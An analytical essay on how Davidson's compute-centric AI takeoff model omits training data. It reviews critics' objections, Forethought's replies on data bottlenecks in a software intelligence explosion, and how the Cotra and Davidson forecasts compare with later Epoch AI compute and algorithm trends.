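In each equation, K, L and C are the amounts used in that activity. A larger training run produces AI that can do more tasks, which raises f in all three. The extra research improves software and chips, and the extra output pays for more chips. Effective compute therefore grows faster, which allows a larger training run and more copies of the AI. Under these equations, once AI performs about a quarter of the tasks, it contributes more to the growth of research than rising human investment does.

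The full simulation uses a more complicated form in which the tasks AI cannot yet do limit the gains from automating the others. For example, if AI automated half of all tasks, output would rise between twofold and eightfold, depending on how many copies of the AI were running.

With human investment alone, the full simulation takes about 12 years to cross the central gap, longer than Davidson's rough estimate of eight because it includes more bottlenecks. Automation reduces this to about five years. He then ran 10,000 simulations with random inputs, redrawing any that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research. This reduced the median gap from 10,000-fold to about 2,000-fold and the median takeoff to about four years. The median takeoff fell to about three years when he allowed for the possibility that research is easier to automate than other work.

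### Where a data input would go

In *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the equations for output, chip research and software research have no input for data. Their five inputs are capital, labour, effective compute, the level of automation and total factor productivity, which is economists' term for growth that the other inputs do not explain.

The step from training to capability also has no term for data. Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, state the assumption as a formula in which AI capability equals training compute times the quality of algorithms. In the model, a developer who can pay for a 1e34 FLOP training run gets the corresponding AI, regardless of what data is available.

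The simplest way to add data is to limit how much compute a training run can use. At 20 tokens per parameter, a dataset of D tokens is enough for a run of about 0.3 × D² FLOP. A strict version of the missing term would be:

effective compute = software × the smaller of (physical FLOP, 0.3 × D²)

This is too strict, because a developer with spare compute can still benefit from training a larger model on the same text. But it shows how a data shortage would affect the whole framework. If D stops growing, extra chips no longer increase the share of tasks AI can do, and the feedback loops weaken.

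D would also need its own equation, showing how the supply of data grows with spending, human work, AI work and time. That equation is much harder to write. Davidson could estimate the returns to chip research from decades of records on spending and prices, but there is no comparable record of how much useful training data a dollar or an hour of work produces.

No input represents data, so none of the 10,000 simulations varied it. The range of 0.8 to 12.5 years therefore reflects uncertainty about compute, research and investment, but not about whether enough data will be available.

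### What Davidson wrote about data

Davidson was open about the omission. Near the start of the Open Philanthropy summary, he wrote that the framework treats software and compute as inputs to AI development, "but not data/environments". He included "Doesn't model data/environment inputs to AI development" in a longer list of limitations, and put this limitation first on his slides. He also told a reader that leaving out the cost of data felt like a significant limitation.

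Davidson thought the omission could bias the result either way. Takeoff could be slower than his model predicts if data takes a long time to increase, or faster if it increases quickly. A faster takeoff makes sense if data can replace compute. He suggested that a fuller framework might have a "FLOP-data gap", which developers could cross either with more compute or with more and better data, so a rapid improvement in data would let them cross sooner. But if each step needs both, plentiful data wouldn't make takeoff faster than his model predicts, because the model already ignores any shortage of data.

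His other remarks suggest that slower is more likely. He expected rising investment and AI automation to increase the supply of data as well as compute, but noted that high-quality data was not already doubling every one to three years. Data would therefore start from a slower trend. He included high-quality data and environments among the unmodeled bottlenecks in his strongest case for a slow takeoff, and did not mention data in his strongest case for a fast one.

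Davidson partly addressed the problem by expecting takeoff to last about 30% longer than in the simulations, because of delays in deploying AI and reassigning workers, and unmodeled work such as gathering data. On a median of 2.9 years, that adds about ten months, only some of which is for data. The 30% was a rough judgment. His personal median was still three years, since he also gave more probability to a takeoff of less than a year.

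Two footnotes in the *Takeoff speeds report* also concern data. In one, Davidson says that Cotra's method leaves out data as an input and calls her estimate "conservative" for that reason. "Conservative" seems to be a slip, because leaving out a necessary input makes a forecast too early, and a forecast that is too early is usually called aggressive.

The other footnote contains the assumption that there will be enough data. Davidson was using the difference between chimpanzee and human brains to estimate the effective FLOP gap. A larger brain does not come with proportionally more experience to learn from. He noted that brains therefore do not scale their data optimally, "but we will be able to do this in ML" (machine learning). He gave no argument for this. It may have seemed safe in 2022, when developers still had unused text, but it has to hold for AI that can do nearly all cognitive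 work.

### Data inside the training requirement

Some assumptions about data enter through the training requirement, although the equations have no data term. Davidson used Cotra's probability distribution for that requirement but raised the median tenfold, from 1e35 to 1e36 FLOP, because automating all cognitive tasks is harder than transforming the economy. He also cut the probability that training would take more compute than evolution used, from 10% to 4%.

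Most of Cotra's anchors include the amount of data in the FLOP total, so Davidson's requirement includes it too. His requirement also keeps her condition that suitable data and environments are available, and neither of his changes accounts for the chance that they are not. The tenfold increase could mean different amounts of extra data. At a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, the dataset would be about three times larger. If the extra compute went into longer tasks for a model of the same size, the model would need ten times as much experience.

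Davidson's estimate of the effective FLOP gap also depends on data. One reason he gave why some tasks might be much harder for AI than others is that some have far more demonstrations or human feedback to learn from. He compared AlphaStar with GPT-1, an early language model of similar size. AlphaStar took about 2e23 FLOP to train, roughly 20,000 times as much as GPT-1's 1e19 or so. He attributed the difference partly to AlphaStar's longer horizon and noisier training data.

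This comparison turns a difference in data into a difference in compute, which is reasonable for StarCraft because a developer can run more games. It doesn't work for a task that has few recorded examples and no simulator. Even unlimited compute might not be enough for such a task, in which case no finite FLOP gap would describe the difference.

Leaving out data also casts doubt on how Davidson redrew his inputs. He excluded combinations under which AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy, because it plainly could not. But a combination might be right about the compute required even though developers lacked the data to build the systems. If so, he excluded some large gaps that he should have kept, and the median gap should be closer to his original guess of 10,000. The effect is limited, since excluding these combinations shortened the median takeoff by only about a year.

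### Data inside the software term

Better data can also count as better software. Davidson defined software as the factor by which developers have reduced the FLOP needed to reach a given capability since 2020. If a developer removes duplicate and low-quality pages from its training text and then reaches the same test score with half the compute, software has doubled by this definition, even though the training algorithm is unchanged.

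This is a sensible way to measure past progress, but it creates a problem for forecasting. In the model, software improves through human and AI research and the computers used to run experiments. If part of the improvement comes from better data, the model assumes that these same inputs can produce that data. They probably can when the work consists of filtering text or writing programming exercises with automatic tests. But if researchers need the results of a year-long project, they will still have to wait a year, even with ten times as many AI researchers.

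The evidence for Davidson's software trend comes from a task with plenty of data. OpenAI measured the compute needed to match AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. That amount halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2020. Davidson combined this with estimates of research spending, then halved the resulting returns, as Cotra had done with her trend, because researchers on ImageNet get unusually quick feedback. This adjustment might happen to cover some difficulties with data. But the photographs were available throughout, so the trend shows how fast researchers can save compute once they have a dataset, and is weak evidence about tasks that lack one.

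The software term already includes data improvements, so a modeler who added a separate data term would have to remove them from the software term to avoid counting them twice. Past measurements of software progress do not separate data improvements from other improvements.

### How fast the dataset would have to grow

The framework does not give the size of a dataset, but a rough calculation shows how fast it might have to grow. If developers keep the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed, as the Chinchilla rule recommends, the dataset grows with the square root of physical compute. Davidson used the same rule when he estimated how training compute rises with model size. For the takeoff, this gives:

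growth of dataset = √(effective FLOP gap ÷ growth of software)

The dataset grows 100-fold if physical compute closes the whole 10,000-fold gap, but only tenfold if software supplies a factor of 100 and physical compute supplies the rest. Davidson's slides suggest an even larger share for software, with effective compute growing by 1.3 orders of magnitude a year during takeoff, 0.8 from algorithms and 0.5 from spending and cheaper compute. With that split, the dataset grows about sixfold.

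| How developers close a 10,000-fold gap | Growth of dataset | Doubling time if takeoff lasts three years |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute alone | 100-fold | 5 months |
| Software supplies a factor of 100 | 10-fold | 11 months |
| Davidson's split between software and compute | 6-fold | 14 months |

Davidson said high-quality data was not doubling every one to three years, and even the slowest of these rates is near the fast end of that range. The table slightly overstates the rates, because it combines his best guess for the gap with a median crossing time that came from smaller gaps. In his central scenario, the 10,000-fold gap takes five years to cross, and the first two doubling times become 9 and 18 months.

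Training sets have grown this quickly before. Chinchilla trained on nearly five times as much text as GPT-3 had about two years earlier. But DeepMind could draw on a large reserve of text, which might be gone by the time takeoff begins. Suppose software has improved 100-fold since 2020 by the time AI reaches the 20% milestone. The training run then uses 1e30 physical FLOP and needs about 1.8e15 tokens, six times the 300 trillion that Villalobos and colleagues estimated for the stock of public text. If the training set then grows another tenfold, it will be 60 times that stock.

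The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- **The ratio of tokens to parameters stays fixed.** If developers instead put most of the extra compute into larger models, the dataset grows less, but they get less capability for their compute.
- **Better software does not change how much data goes with each physical FLOP.** Algorithms that learn more from each example would reduce the growth, perhaps greatly.
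- **The dataset at the 20% milestone is already as large as the ratio requires, with no reserve.** A developer with unused data could grow the training set without finding more.
- **The examples do not get longer.** If a model of fixed size moves to tasks that take 10,000 times as long, its experience has to grow 10,000-fold, not 100-fold.

The last assumption is the weakest. Davidson thought the gap could exceed 100,000-fold if short tasks were enough for the 20% milestone but full automation required tasks lasting months. In that case, counting tokens would greatly understate the problem, because the developer would need a different kind of data.

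Davidson thought that using more compute on each problem after training could reduce the compute needed for the final training run by a factor of 10 to 1,000. At a fixed ratio of data to parameters, that would shrink the final dataset by a factor of about 3 to 30, which could offset much of the growth in the table.

### A level by one date, or a rate throughout

Cotra's forecast requires a certain amount of data by a certain date. Developers can take decades to collect it, and it doesn't matter whether they collect most of it early or late. Davidson's forecast also requires a certain amount at each milestone, but the milestones are close together. Unless developers have stockpiled the data beforehand, the supply has to grow at an increasing rate during takeoff.

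In the median results from the Open Philanthropy summary, FLOP per dollar doubles every 2.7 years five years before full automation, every 1.2 years two years before, and every 0.3 years one year before. If spending stays constant and the token ratio is fixed, a dataset's doubling time has to be twice as long, which is 5.4 years, then 2.4 years, then about seven months. Rising spending would shorten each of these times.

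AI can generate some kinds of training data by writing exercises, checking the answers and practising in simulations, and it can generate more as compute becomes cheaper. Davidson's feedback loops would apply to this data too, so leaving it out might not change his result much. Other data depends on human judgement or real-world events. If developers need the results of one six-month trial before they can design the next, they can complete only six in a three-year takeoff, however much compute they have.

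The data supply would not need to grow rapidly if developers built a stockpile, and they could collect text, code and records of human work years in advance. They would find it harder to prepare data for tasks that only become possible with better AI, such as records of how a nearly automated company responds to its AI's decisions. Davidson's feedback loops also leave less time to prepare. With essentially the same training requirement, his median date for full automation is 2043, compared with the 2053 he gives for Cotra's forecast.

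An error about data also has a larger relative effect on a duration than on a distant date. A one-year wait for data would make a three-year takeoff a third longer but hardly change a forecast centred on the 2050s. The delay could be much greater if slow data blocked the feedback loops. Davidson's central scenario takes five years with automation and 12 without it. If a lack of data cancelled the whole speed-up from automation but left the rest of the model unchanged, takeoff would last about seven years longer. His 30% adjustment would add one or two years to the same scenario.

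## Objections to the takeoff framework's missing data term, and the replies

Davidson thought that leaving out data could make his takeoff forecast either too fast or too slow. His critics considered both possibilities, and much of their disagreement is about how developers would overcome a data shortage. Developers might have to collect data for one kind of work after another, or they might find a training method that needs far less data for every kind.

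### A drag on progress, or a delay and then a jump

snewman, a software engineer best known for Writely, the program that became Google Docs, brought up data while arguing on LessWrong that self-improving AI might never take off. In *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, he guessed that AI able to do every task in AI research would in effect multiply the number of people working on AI by about 100. But by then developers would also have outgrown text written by people, which is unlikely to carry a model past human ability.

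After reading Davidson's report, snewman named four inputs to AI progress: researchers' thinking, training data, the compute used to train models and the compute used to run them. He expected AI to multiply the thinking fastest, so that data and training compute would slow progress. At first he thought Davidson had left out both data and training compute. In the comments on *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, a reader who worked at OpenAI pointed out that training compute is the most prominent variable in the model. Snewman accepted the correction, which did not affect his point about data.

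He didn't estimate the size of the drag, which depends on how far extra research labour can replace missing data. If progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.7 times data to the power 0.3, a hundredfold increase in labour with no extra data speeds progress up about 25-fold. If every advance instead needs labour and data in fixed proportions, the same increase doesn't speed progress up at all.

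The OpenAI employee agreed that the model ignores data bottlenecks. He wrote that human-level AI would arrive later if data turned out to be the limit. Takeoff might also be slower, or in some scenarios faster, depending on how developers eventually solved the problem.

He didn't describe the faster scenario, but Davidson's central numbers show how it could happen. With human investment alone, effective compute grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, so crossing the gap from 1e32 to 1e36 FLOP takes eight years. Suppose a lack of data keeps AI below the 20% milestone until effective compute reaches 1e35, and researchers then find a method that makes the existing data sufficient. AI passes the 20% milestone six years late, with only a factor of ten left to go, which takes two more years. Full automation arrives on the original date, but takeoff lasts two years instead of eight. (This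 assumes that spending keeps growing during the wait. In Davidson's model, investment rises sharply only after AI can automate about 6% of tasks, and a data shortage might delay that too.)

Takeoff would be slower if each field needed its own data. AI would then reach the first milestone in work with plenty of text and code, but progress on other work would be delayed until data became available. In a separate exchange, snewman argued that language models had improved so quickly because of "stupendous amounts of training data", and that there was no similar supply for complex debugging or for chains of thought lasting days or weeks. Such tasks seem more likely to delay the second milestone than the first.

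The OpenAI employee doubted that data would slow progress much. He expected AI systems around human level to learn from each other's work, as mathematicians learn from each other's proofs, and he thought researchers might also work out how the brain learns from so little data. The comparison with mathematics supports his view only in fields where AI systems can reliably judge each other's work. It also applies mainly to AI already near human level, so it is less relevant to the earlier part of takeoff.

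Davidson had a better answer to the worry that AI will outgrow human text as training data. The takeoff he models ends when AI can do all the cognitive tasks that people do, and developers can use human examples until then, so a lack of superhuman data would mainly slow progress after that point.

### A supply of data that could shrink

Trent Kannegieter argued in *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds 2023* that the supply of good data might get worse, not just grow too slowly. The review gives five independent reasons to expect later dates than Davidson's. The first is that the equation for effective compute omits the quality of datasets and developers' continued access to them. Kannegieter presented the review to Davidson, who encouraged him to publish it.

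One threat was that AI-written text would fill the internet and pass its errors on to later models. Kannegieter compared this to photographing a photograph. If each copy keeps 90% of the previous one's accuracy, less than half remains after seven copies. Paying people for fresh data might not help, because a study he cited found that 33% to 46% of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, used language models to do the work.

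The comparison with photographs is too pessimistic because it assumes that each model learns only from the previous model's output. Developers can keep the text they already have, so pollution is a bigger problem for new text. Forethought notes that, with current methods, training on a mixture that includes some human data often works better than training on synthetic data alone.

The other threats were legal and commercial. Technology companies could easily pay a fine for copying books, but a court might ban models trained on them. Publishers could withdraw their articles, as The New York Times had begun to do. Unions and professional bodies could restrict the use of their members' work. Kannegieter thought this unlikely in most professions but more plausible in healthcare, which makes up 18% of the US economy.

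Losing general text would probably have a modest effect. At 20 tokens per parameter, losing half the dataset cuts the compute of the largest balanced training run to a quarter. If training compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year, that is a delay of a little over a year. Losing the records of a whole profession, such as medicine, is more serious for Davidson's forecast, because his second milestone requires AI that can do every cognitive task, and more text from other fields may not teach it that profession's work.

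Kannegieter thought that these threats could delay AI by years and leave many sectors "functionally immune to automation", but he gave no separate figure for data. He did give one for another of his objections, that research teams duplicate each other's work, which moves full automation from 2040 to 2045. Davidson's online model has a setting for duplicated research, which a critic can change to see the new date, but it has no setting for data.

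### Whether algorithms are the real constraint

Kannegieter's second objection was that 2020-era models could not reason abstractly, however much compute developers gave them. He used "reason abstractly" to mean drawing a rule from a few cases and applying it to a new one. His evidence included ARC, a set of visual puzzles on which the best program in November 2023 scored 31% and people averaged 84%.

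That evidence is weaker now, because later models can solve most of these puzzles. But developers did more than add compute to 2020 methods to achieve this, so the result does not show that Davidson's starting assumption was right. It is also weak evidence about jobs, where fewer tasks are clear puzzles with checkable answers.

The objection about reasoning is closely connected to the one about data, because the worse a model generalises, the more of the missing data it needs. A person who has never seen a lorry carrying traffic lights can work out that the lights don't apply to other drivers. A system that generalises poorly needs examples of such cases, and there are too many odd cases to collect. Kannegieter added that experts leave much of what they know unrecorded, that trial runs in dangerous work can be very costly, and that many tasks have no agreed measure of success.

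Davidson replied in the comments that he broadly agreed with the point about data, but that synthetic data might eventually be better than random internet text. He also thought that abstraction might come with scale, but said that full automation might need new algorithms, for example for memory, and that this could delay it significantly. Kannegieter answered that each synthetic example would have to represent the real world accurately, and that the collection as a whole would have to contain rare and common cases in the right proportions.

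Another commenter, Nathan, disagreed that data was scarce. He thought developers already had more data and compute than they could use well, and were limited by their algorithms. He expected language models only slightly better than those of the time to help researchers read papers, write code and test more ideas, leading to new designs that reason far better and need much less data and compute. He warned that the resulting jump would break with past trends.

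If Nathan is right, a shortage of data under current methods is a poor guide to the future. But his argument does not support the compute-centric framework either. Kannegieter pointed out that Davidson assumes 2020 algorithms would be good enough with sufficient compute, whereas Nathan doubted that scaling up existing language models would produce general intelligence. Someone who agrees with Nathan should expect the arrival of general intelligence to depend on when researchers find a new design, and takeoff after that to be faster than Davidson predicts. Kannegieter thought that AI still needed another major breakthrough or two, and named robotics and specialised knowledge as fields where good data was already scarce.

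### Forethought's answer to the data objection

On 8 September 2026, Forethought published a more systematic answer. According to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Davidson is a senior research fellow there and expects AI to learn efficiently from small amounts of data quite soon. The answer concerns a narrower process than his 2023 framework does, a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI algorithms at an accelerating rate while the amount of hardware stays roughly constant.

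Forethought separates three kinds of data shortage. A developer short on quantity needs more data like the data it already has. A developer short on quality needs better examples of the same skills, such as an expert's solutions in place of a student's. A developer short on coverage needs data on skills that its dataset lacks. For instance, it might have thousands of finished financial models but no record of how anyone built one.

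Forethought concedes the most about the period before the intelligence explosion begins. Code is abundant, but there is little data showing good judgement about which research to pursue. If skills learned in training environments continue to transfer poorly, developers may have to record researchers' screens or build environments for most parts of their work. Forethought says this might significantly delay the automation of AI research, but doesn't estimate how long the delay would be. This is a large concession for Davidson's framework, because its feedback loops need AI that can do part of that research.

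Once the explosion is under way, Forethought expects data to be less of a problem. An AI company can watch its own research closely, see where its models fail, and make demonstrations and tests to correct those failures. Human experts can help until quite late in the process.

### Whether better software removes the need for more data

Forethought dismisses the objection that there will be too little data. It argues that forecasts of a software explosion extend the past trend in training efficiency, which it defines as getting the same capabilities from less compute and less data, so the feedback loop does not depend on larger datasets. Researchers need more experiments to improve the algorithms, but they can use the same data in each one.

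In a footnote, Forethought adds that data could not grow by orders of magnitude in such an explosion anyway, because each extra token takes compute to process and, by definition, compute hardly changes. It allows one exception, which is that developers could make a one-time gain by rewarding each step of a practice task instead of only the final result.

Davidson's framework gives the same answer if software closes the whole effective FLOP gap, because the dataset then does not grow. But closing the gap with physical compute would have meant training on 100 times as much data. The software therefore has to make a model trained on the original dataset as capable as one trained with older methods on 100 times as much data.

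Past progress gives mixed evidence that software can do this. The gains on ImageNet support Forethought's argument because the photographs stayed the same. However, researchers were matching a 2012 result, while a takeoff requires AI to reach new levels of ability.

The Chinchilla result is a counterexample, because it let developers match Gopher with less compute but more text. A trend that measures only compute does not distinguish this from a method that needs less compute and less text.

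Forethought itself thinks it quite plausible that a large fraction of the measured gains came from better data rather than better algorithms, which adds to the doubt. It also says that nobody knows clearly how much more efficiently language models now learn from each example than they used to. If that is unclear, past trends can't establish that software progress has been reducing the need for data. Datasets grew throughout the era of language models, and how much of the progress researchers would have made without that growth is still an open question.

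Some algorithms also work better at larger scale. Forethought suggests that progress might have been half as fast if the compute in each training run had stayed constant, and concedes that this could very plausibly block an explosion. The result depends on a quantity called r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. With fixed hardware, progress accelerates only if r is above 1. Davidson's 2023 model used 1.25, and halving it gives about 0.63, so progress would slow down instead. (That figure already includes his halving for ImageNet's quick feedback, so a second halving may count part of the same problem twice.)

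Forethought had discussed compute separately in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), and it classifies this as a compute bottleneck because compute is the input that stays fixed in a software explosion. That makes sense for a software explosion but not for Davidson's framework, in which physical compute keeps growing. If chips became plentiful but data did not, a lack of data could still keep developers from getting the gains from algorithms that need both.

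### Slower steps that still speed up

Forethought expects two other shortages to slow the explosion, one of which is a shortage of high-quality data. Developers now improve their data by filtering out bad examples and paying experts for good ones, but these methods only bring it up to the level of the best people. Beyond that, AI must make better examples itself. This takes compute, but it is possible because checking an answer is often easier than finding it.

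The other is what Forethought calls a "paradigm tax". Today's models learned about the transformer from millions of posts, tutorials and pieces of code that people wrote. If AI invents a replacement, no such material will exist. A few papers by the inventor would not be enough, because current models are trained on 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person processes in a lifetime. AI that had caught up with human researchers could then fall behind them again on its own inventions.

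AI companies could generate many examples of each new technique or improve how models learn, but both take work. They could also avoid unfamiliar techniques, but they would then miss some of the best ones. Forethought credits the researcher Carl Shulman with the point that AI's disadvantage with new techniques should eventually become an advantage. Thousands of copies of an AI system could practise a new technique at once, while no person can have ten years' experience of it.

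In both cases, progress could still accelerate despite the slowdown. Forethought imagines an explosion that takes four months to get from human level to somewhat above it, then one month to reach superintelligence. If a shortage makes every step 50% longer, the steps take six months and six weeks, so the second is still much shorter than the first. Forethought would be surprised if data made the explosion take more than twice as long.

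The argument depends on the slowdown being about the same at each step. This example leaves plenty of room for error, because the second step would have to take six times as long as planned before it was no faster than the first. If the planned steps were four months and three months, though, the second would only have to take twice as long as planned. Better demonstrations might well cost more to produce at each level, and Forethought gives no measurements of how that cost changes. It does offer some evidence against a large effect. In many fields, data quality has already been approaching the level of the best people, and progress there has plausibly not slowed.

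A reader who replied to the Forethought newsletter thought the shortage might prevent acceleration until AI learns from examples about as efficiently as people do. Researchers need good judgement about which ideas to try, and as their field advances they have to update it from only a few recent results. Forethought had considered a similar objection, and expects AI to match human researchers before it learns as efficiently as they do, by making up for poor judgement with constant checking, testing and long thinking. The disagreement is about whether many fast researchers with worse judgement can replace a smaller number with better judgement.

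### Data for the rest of the economy

An AI system that excels at AI research still has to learn other jobs before Davidson's takeoff is complete. Forethought expects the intelligence explosion to produce a learning method at least as efficient as a person's, so AI would no longer need millions of recorded attempts at each task. If 1,000 people in each job wore cameras and recorded their screens for four months, the recordings would contain about 300 years of experience for each job.

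Sceptics might doubt that a learning method developed on computer tasks would work elsewhere. Forethought answers that a learning method can work in new areas even if a model trained with it does not. A network trained on chess plays Go badly, but AlphaZero's training method worked for both games. Transformers were invented for text but also work for images, sound and robot control. Companies could also test a new method on very different tasks, from computer games to government software, before relying on it in the physical world.

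This is a good answer to the doubt about transfer, but it doesn't solve the problem of slow feedback. Four months of recordings from 1,000 people contain a lot of work but no complete year-long project. A system that learns as efficiently as a person may also need to act, make mistakes and see the results, as a person does, and it can't do that by watching someone else.

Forethought is more worried that companies will refuse to share their records. Many of them rely on private data to keep competitors away. An AI company could pay more than the data is worth to its owner, or train a separate system that only the owner may use. The second option seems more likely to work, although AI would learn more slowly than it would from the combined records of many firms.

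A footnote from Forethought shows how the first arrangement could fail even when everyone stands to gain. Three companies in the sandwich industry each earn $1 a year. If all three sell their data, the industry earns $9, or $3 each. If only two sell, the industry earns $5, but the third company controls the scarce input and takes $4. That leaves the two sellers with $1 between them, less than the $2 they earned before. Each company therefore does better by holding out while the others sell. Forethought isn't sure how realistic this is.

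It still guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion, because companies that refused to adopt AI would struggle against rivals that did. That forecast covers most work in some industries, whereas Davidson's 100% milestone includes hospitals, courts and government offices, which face less competitive pressure to hand over their records.

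## How the forecasts have fared, and whether later models include data

Ignoring a data shortage would normally make a forecast too early, but Cotra's now looks too late to many forecasters. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, revisited her report in February 2026 to find out why. He put current opinion between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and said the later dates come mostly from people who expect today's methods to fail.

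### Where the 2020 forecast went wrong

Alexander relied on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who had put Epoch AI's measurements and projections into Davidson's model. Cotra and Davidson came close on how fast spending would grow and how fast computation would get cheaper. They made a smaller mistake by ignoring the growing length of training runs. Their large error was expecting algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, when the later estimate is 200%, or a tripling.

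| Growth per year | Cotra's trends after 2025 | Figures Alexander used | Epoch AI's figures, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical training compute | 1.9-fold | 3.6-fold | 5-fold |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold | none listed |
| Effective compute | 2.5-fold | 10.7-fold | 15-fold, if efficiency triples |

The first column is calculated from the doubling times in Cotra's report. It makes her compute forecast look less accurate than it was, because she expected spending to grow faster than this until 2025. Alexander also wrote that Cotra and Davidson expected 3.6-fold growth in total, but this is probably a mistake, since 3.6 is Alexander's own figure for physical compute alone.

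The figure of 3.6 is lower than the current one in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, which shows the training compute of frontier language models growing fivefold a year since 2020. That rate is consistent with the dashboard's figures for training costs, which grow 3.5-fold a year, and AI chip performance per dollar, which grows 1.49-fold, since the two multiply to 5.2. Crox's use of projections may explain the difference, if they assumed slower future growth. The dashboard gives no rate for algorithms, so it can't confirm the tripling. In an older announcement, Epoch AI said that algorithms and compute had contributed comparable amounts to past improvements, which fits 3.0 and 3.6 much better than it fits Cotra's 1.3.

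These rates can account for most of the error in the date. Alexander describes the forecast as crossing about twelve orders of magnitude. At 2.5-fold a year, that takes 30 years, from 2020 to Cotra's median of 2050, while at 10.7-fold it takes just under 12 years and ends in about 2032.

Crox's recalculation of Davidson's model moved its date from 2040 to 2030. Epoch AI's numbers alone moved it only to late 2034, though Alexander credits them for the 2030 date. Crox also cut the training requirement for full automation from 1e36 FLOP to about 2e32, because he guessed that 2024 AI systems could already do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. At a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, this cut would also shrink the final dataset about 70-fold.

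Another critic, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, had objected that Cotra's model used single fixed values for algorithmic efficiency and for the rate at which computation gets cheaper. Her forecast was therefore too confident, and gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical median forecast. The same objection applies more strongly to data, because the model has no variable for data supply.

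### What the error shows about data

Cotra's forecast date looks too late, so any delay from a lack of data has been outweighed by the forecast's errors in the other direction. A data shortage could still have slowed progress. If effective compute would have grown 15-fold a year with unlimited data and a shortage held it to 10.7-fold, the date would still look much too late. Transformative AI hasn't arrived, so only the trends leading up to it can be checked, not the date itself.

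Those trends show no sign that progress is stopping. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests, has risen by 14 points a year at the frontier since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Epoch AI reports 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Developers train reasoning models partly by rewarding correct answers to problems that a computer can check, so the faster progress came with a shift in data from existing text to practice that the model generates. This supports the people who expected developers to find new sources of data, but it is weaker evidence about progress on work that no computer can check.

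Alexander also infers that Cotra's short-horizon anchor is ruled out, because AI systems have moved past tasks that take seconds without becoming transformative. METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, had found them progressing through tasks that take people hours. If Alexander is right, developers would need longer training tasks, which are scarcer.

METR uses "horizon" to mean the length of a task that a finished model can do, whereas Cotra's use of the term concerns feedback during training. A model trained mostly on short examples may still manage a task that takes a person several hours. If today's models do this, that is evidence for short effective horizons. No one has yet trained a model with the 1e31 FLOP that the short-horizon anchor requires.

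### How far present systems are from 1e31 FLOP

The largest training run Epoch AI knows of was for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025. It used about 5e26 FLOP, so Cotra's median for short horizons is 20,000 times larger. The first run above 1e26 FLOP in Epoch AI's data is Grok-3, from February 2025.

Developers don't always publish these figures, and somebody may have trained a larger model since, but the available computing power limits how much larger it could be. The biggest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. If each performs 1e15 operations a second and the whole centre runs at 40% of capacity for 100 days, the total is about 5e27 FLOP, which is still 2,000 times too small.

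At 20 tokens per parameter, a training run the size of Grok 4's would use about 40 trillion tokens, roughly a seventh of the 300 trillion that Villalobos and colleagues estimated for public text. A run of 1e31 FLOP would use 5,800 trillion, or 140 times as many as the Grok 4 run. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, runs at this ratio would need more than the whole stock about two and a half years after Grok 4 and would reach 1e31 FLOP after about six years. Developers' results so far therefore come from runs that existing text could, in principle, have supplied, whereas Cotra's assumption has to hold for runs that need more text than exists.

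However, developers may never need 1e31 physical FLOP, because Cotra's figure assumes the algorithms of 2020. If efficiency tripled every year until 2025, the Grok 4 run was worth about 1.2e29 FLOP in 2020 terms, about 80 times too small. At 10.7-fold growth a year, that gap would close in less than two years. With the algorithms of 2025, the requirement would be about 4e28 physical FLOP, and a balanced dataset for such a run would have about 370 trillion tokens. The 19-fold shortage of text would then shrink to almost nothing, but only if better algorithms reduce the need for data as well as for compute.

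These faster trends also leave much less time to prepare any missing data, because 1e31 FLOP becomes affordable in about 2027 rather than about 2036, as it did on Cotra's own trends. Karnofsky's optimism about data relied on developers having several decades to obtain it. The faster compute and algorithms improve, the weaker that argument becomes, unless data improves at the same pace.

### Better data inside the estimates of algorithmic progress

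Better training text may have reduced the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Estimates of algorithmic progress could obscure this, because they count reductions from better text as reductions from better algorithms. Epoch AI notes that small language models trained on carefully curated synthetic data can match or beat larger ones trained on a larger amount of ordinary web text.

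Cotra's source for the rate didn't have this problem, because every network in OpenAI's AlexNet comparison was trained on the same photographs. The 16-month halving time is equivalent to an improvement of about 68% a year, which she lowered to about 30%. On a logarithmic scale, that reduction accounts for nearly a third of the gap between 30% and 200%.

The remaining gap, from 1.7-fold to 3.0-fold a year, has at least two possible explanations. Alexander's is that AlexNet was an easy target. He cites later research in which the measured speed of progress varies by an order of magnitude with the difficulty of the task, and matching the best current models is a hard task. The other explanation is better data. If better data explained the entire gap, the improvements between 2020 and 2026 would have been worth about a 30-fold increase in compute.

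That is an upper limit, and the true share is probably smaller. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu later estimated that algorithms for image models improved 2.5-fold a year, with a range from about 1.8 to 6, and Epoch AI used this estimate in its own forecast. If image algorithms improved that fast, little of the 3.0-fold rate for language models needs a separate explanation. But the range is so wide that data could account for nearly all of that rate or none of it.

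Part of Cotra's apparent error about algorithms may therefore be an error about data. Her critics warned that data would fall behind, but it may have improved fast enough to make each unit of compute more effective, an effect her formula also has no term for.

The two explanations have different consequences for a forecast. Researchers might keep finding better algorithms for decades, but a developer can remove the duplicates from a dataset only once. If data supplied the whole difference between 1.7 and 3.0, and its contribution now ended, effective compute would grow about sixfold a year instead of 10.7-fold, and the next four orders of magnitude would take five years instead of four. The delay is modest because most of the growth comes from physical compute. It would be longer if a data shortage also reduced the benefit of extra compute.

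### The Direct Approach: data in the requirement but not the supply

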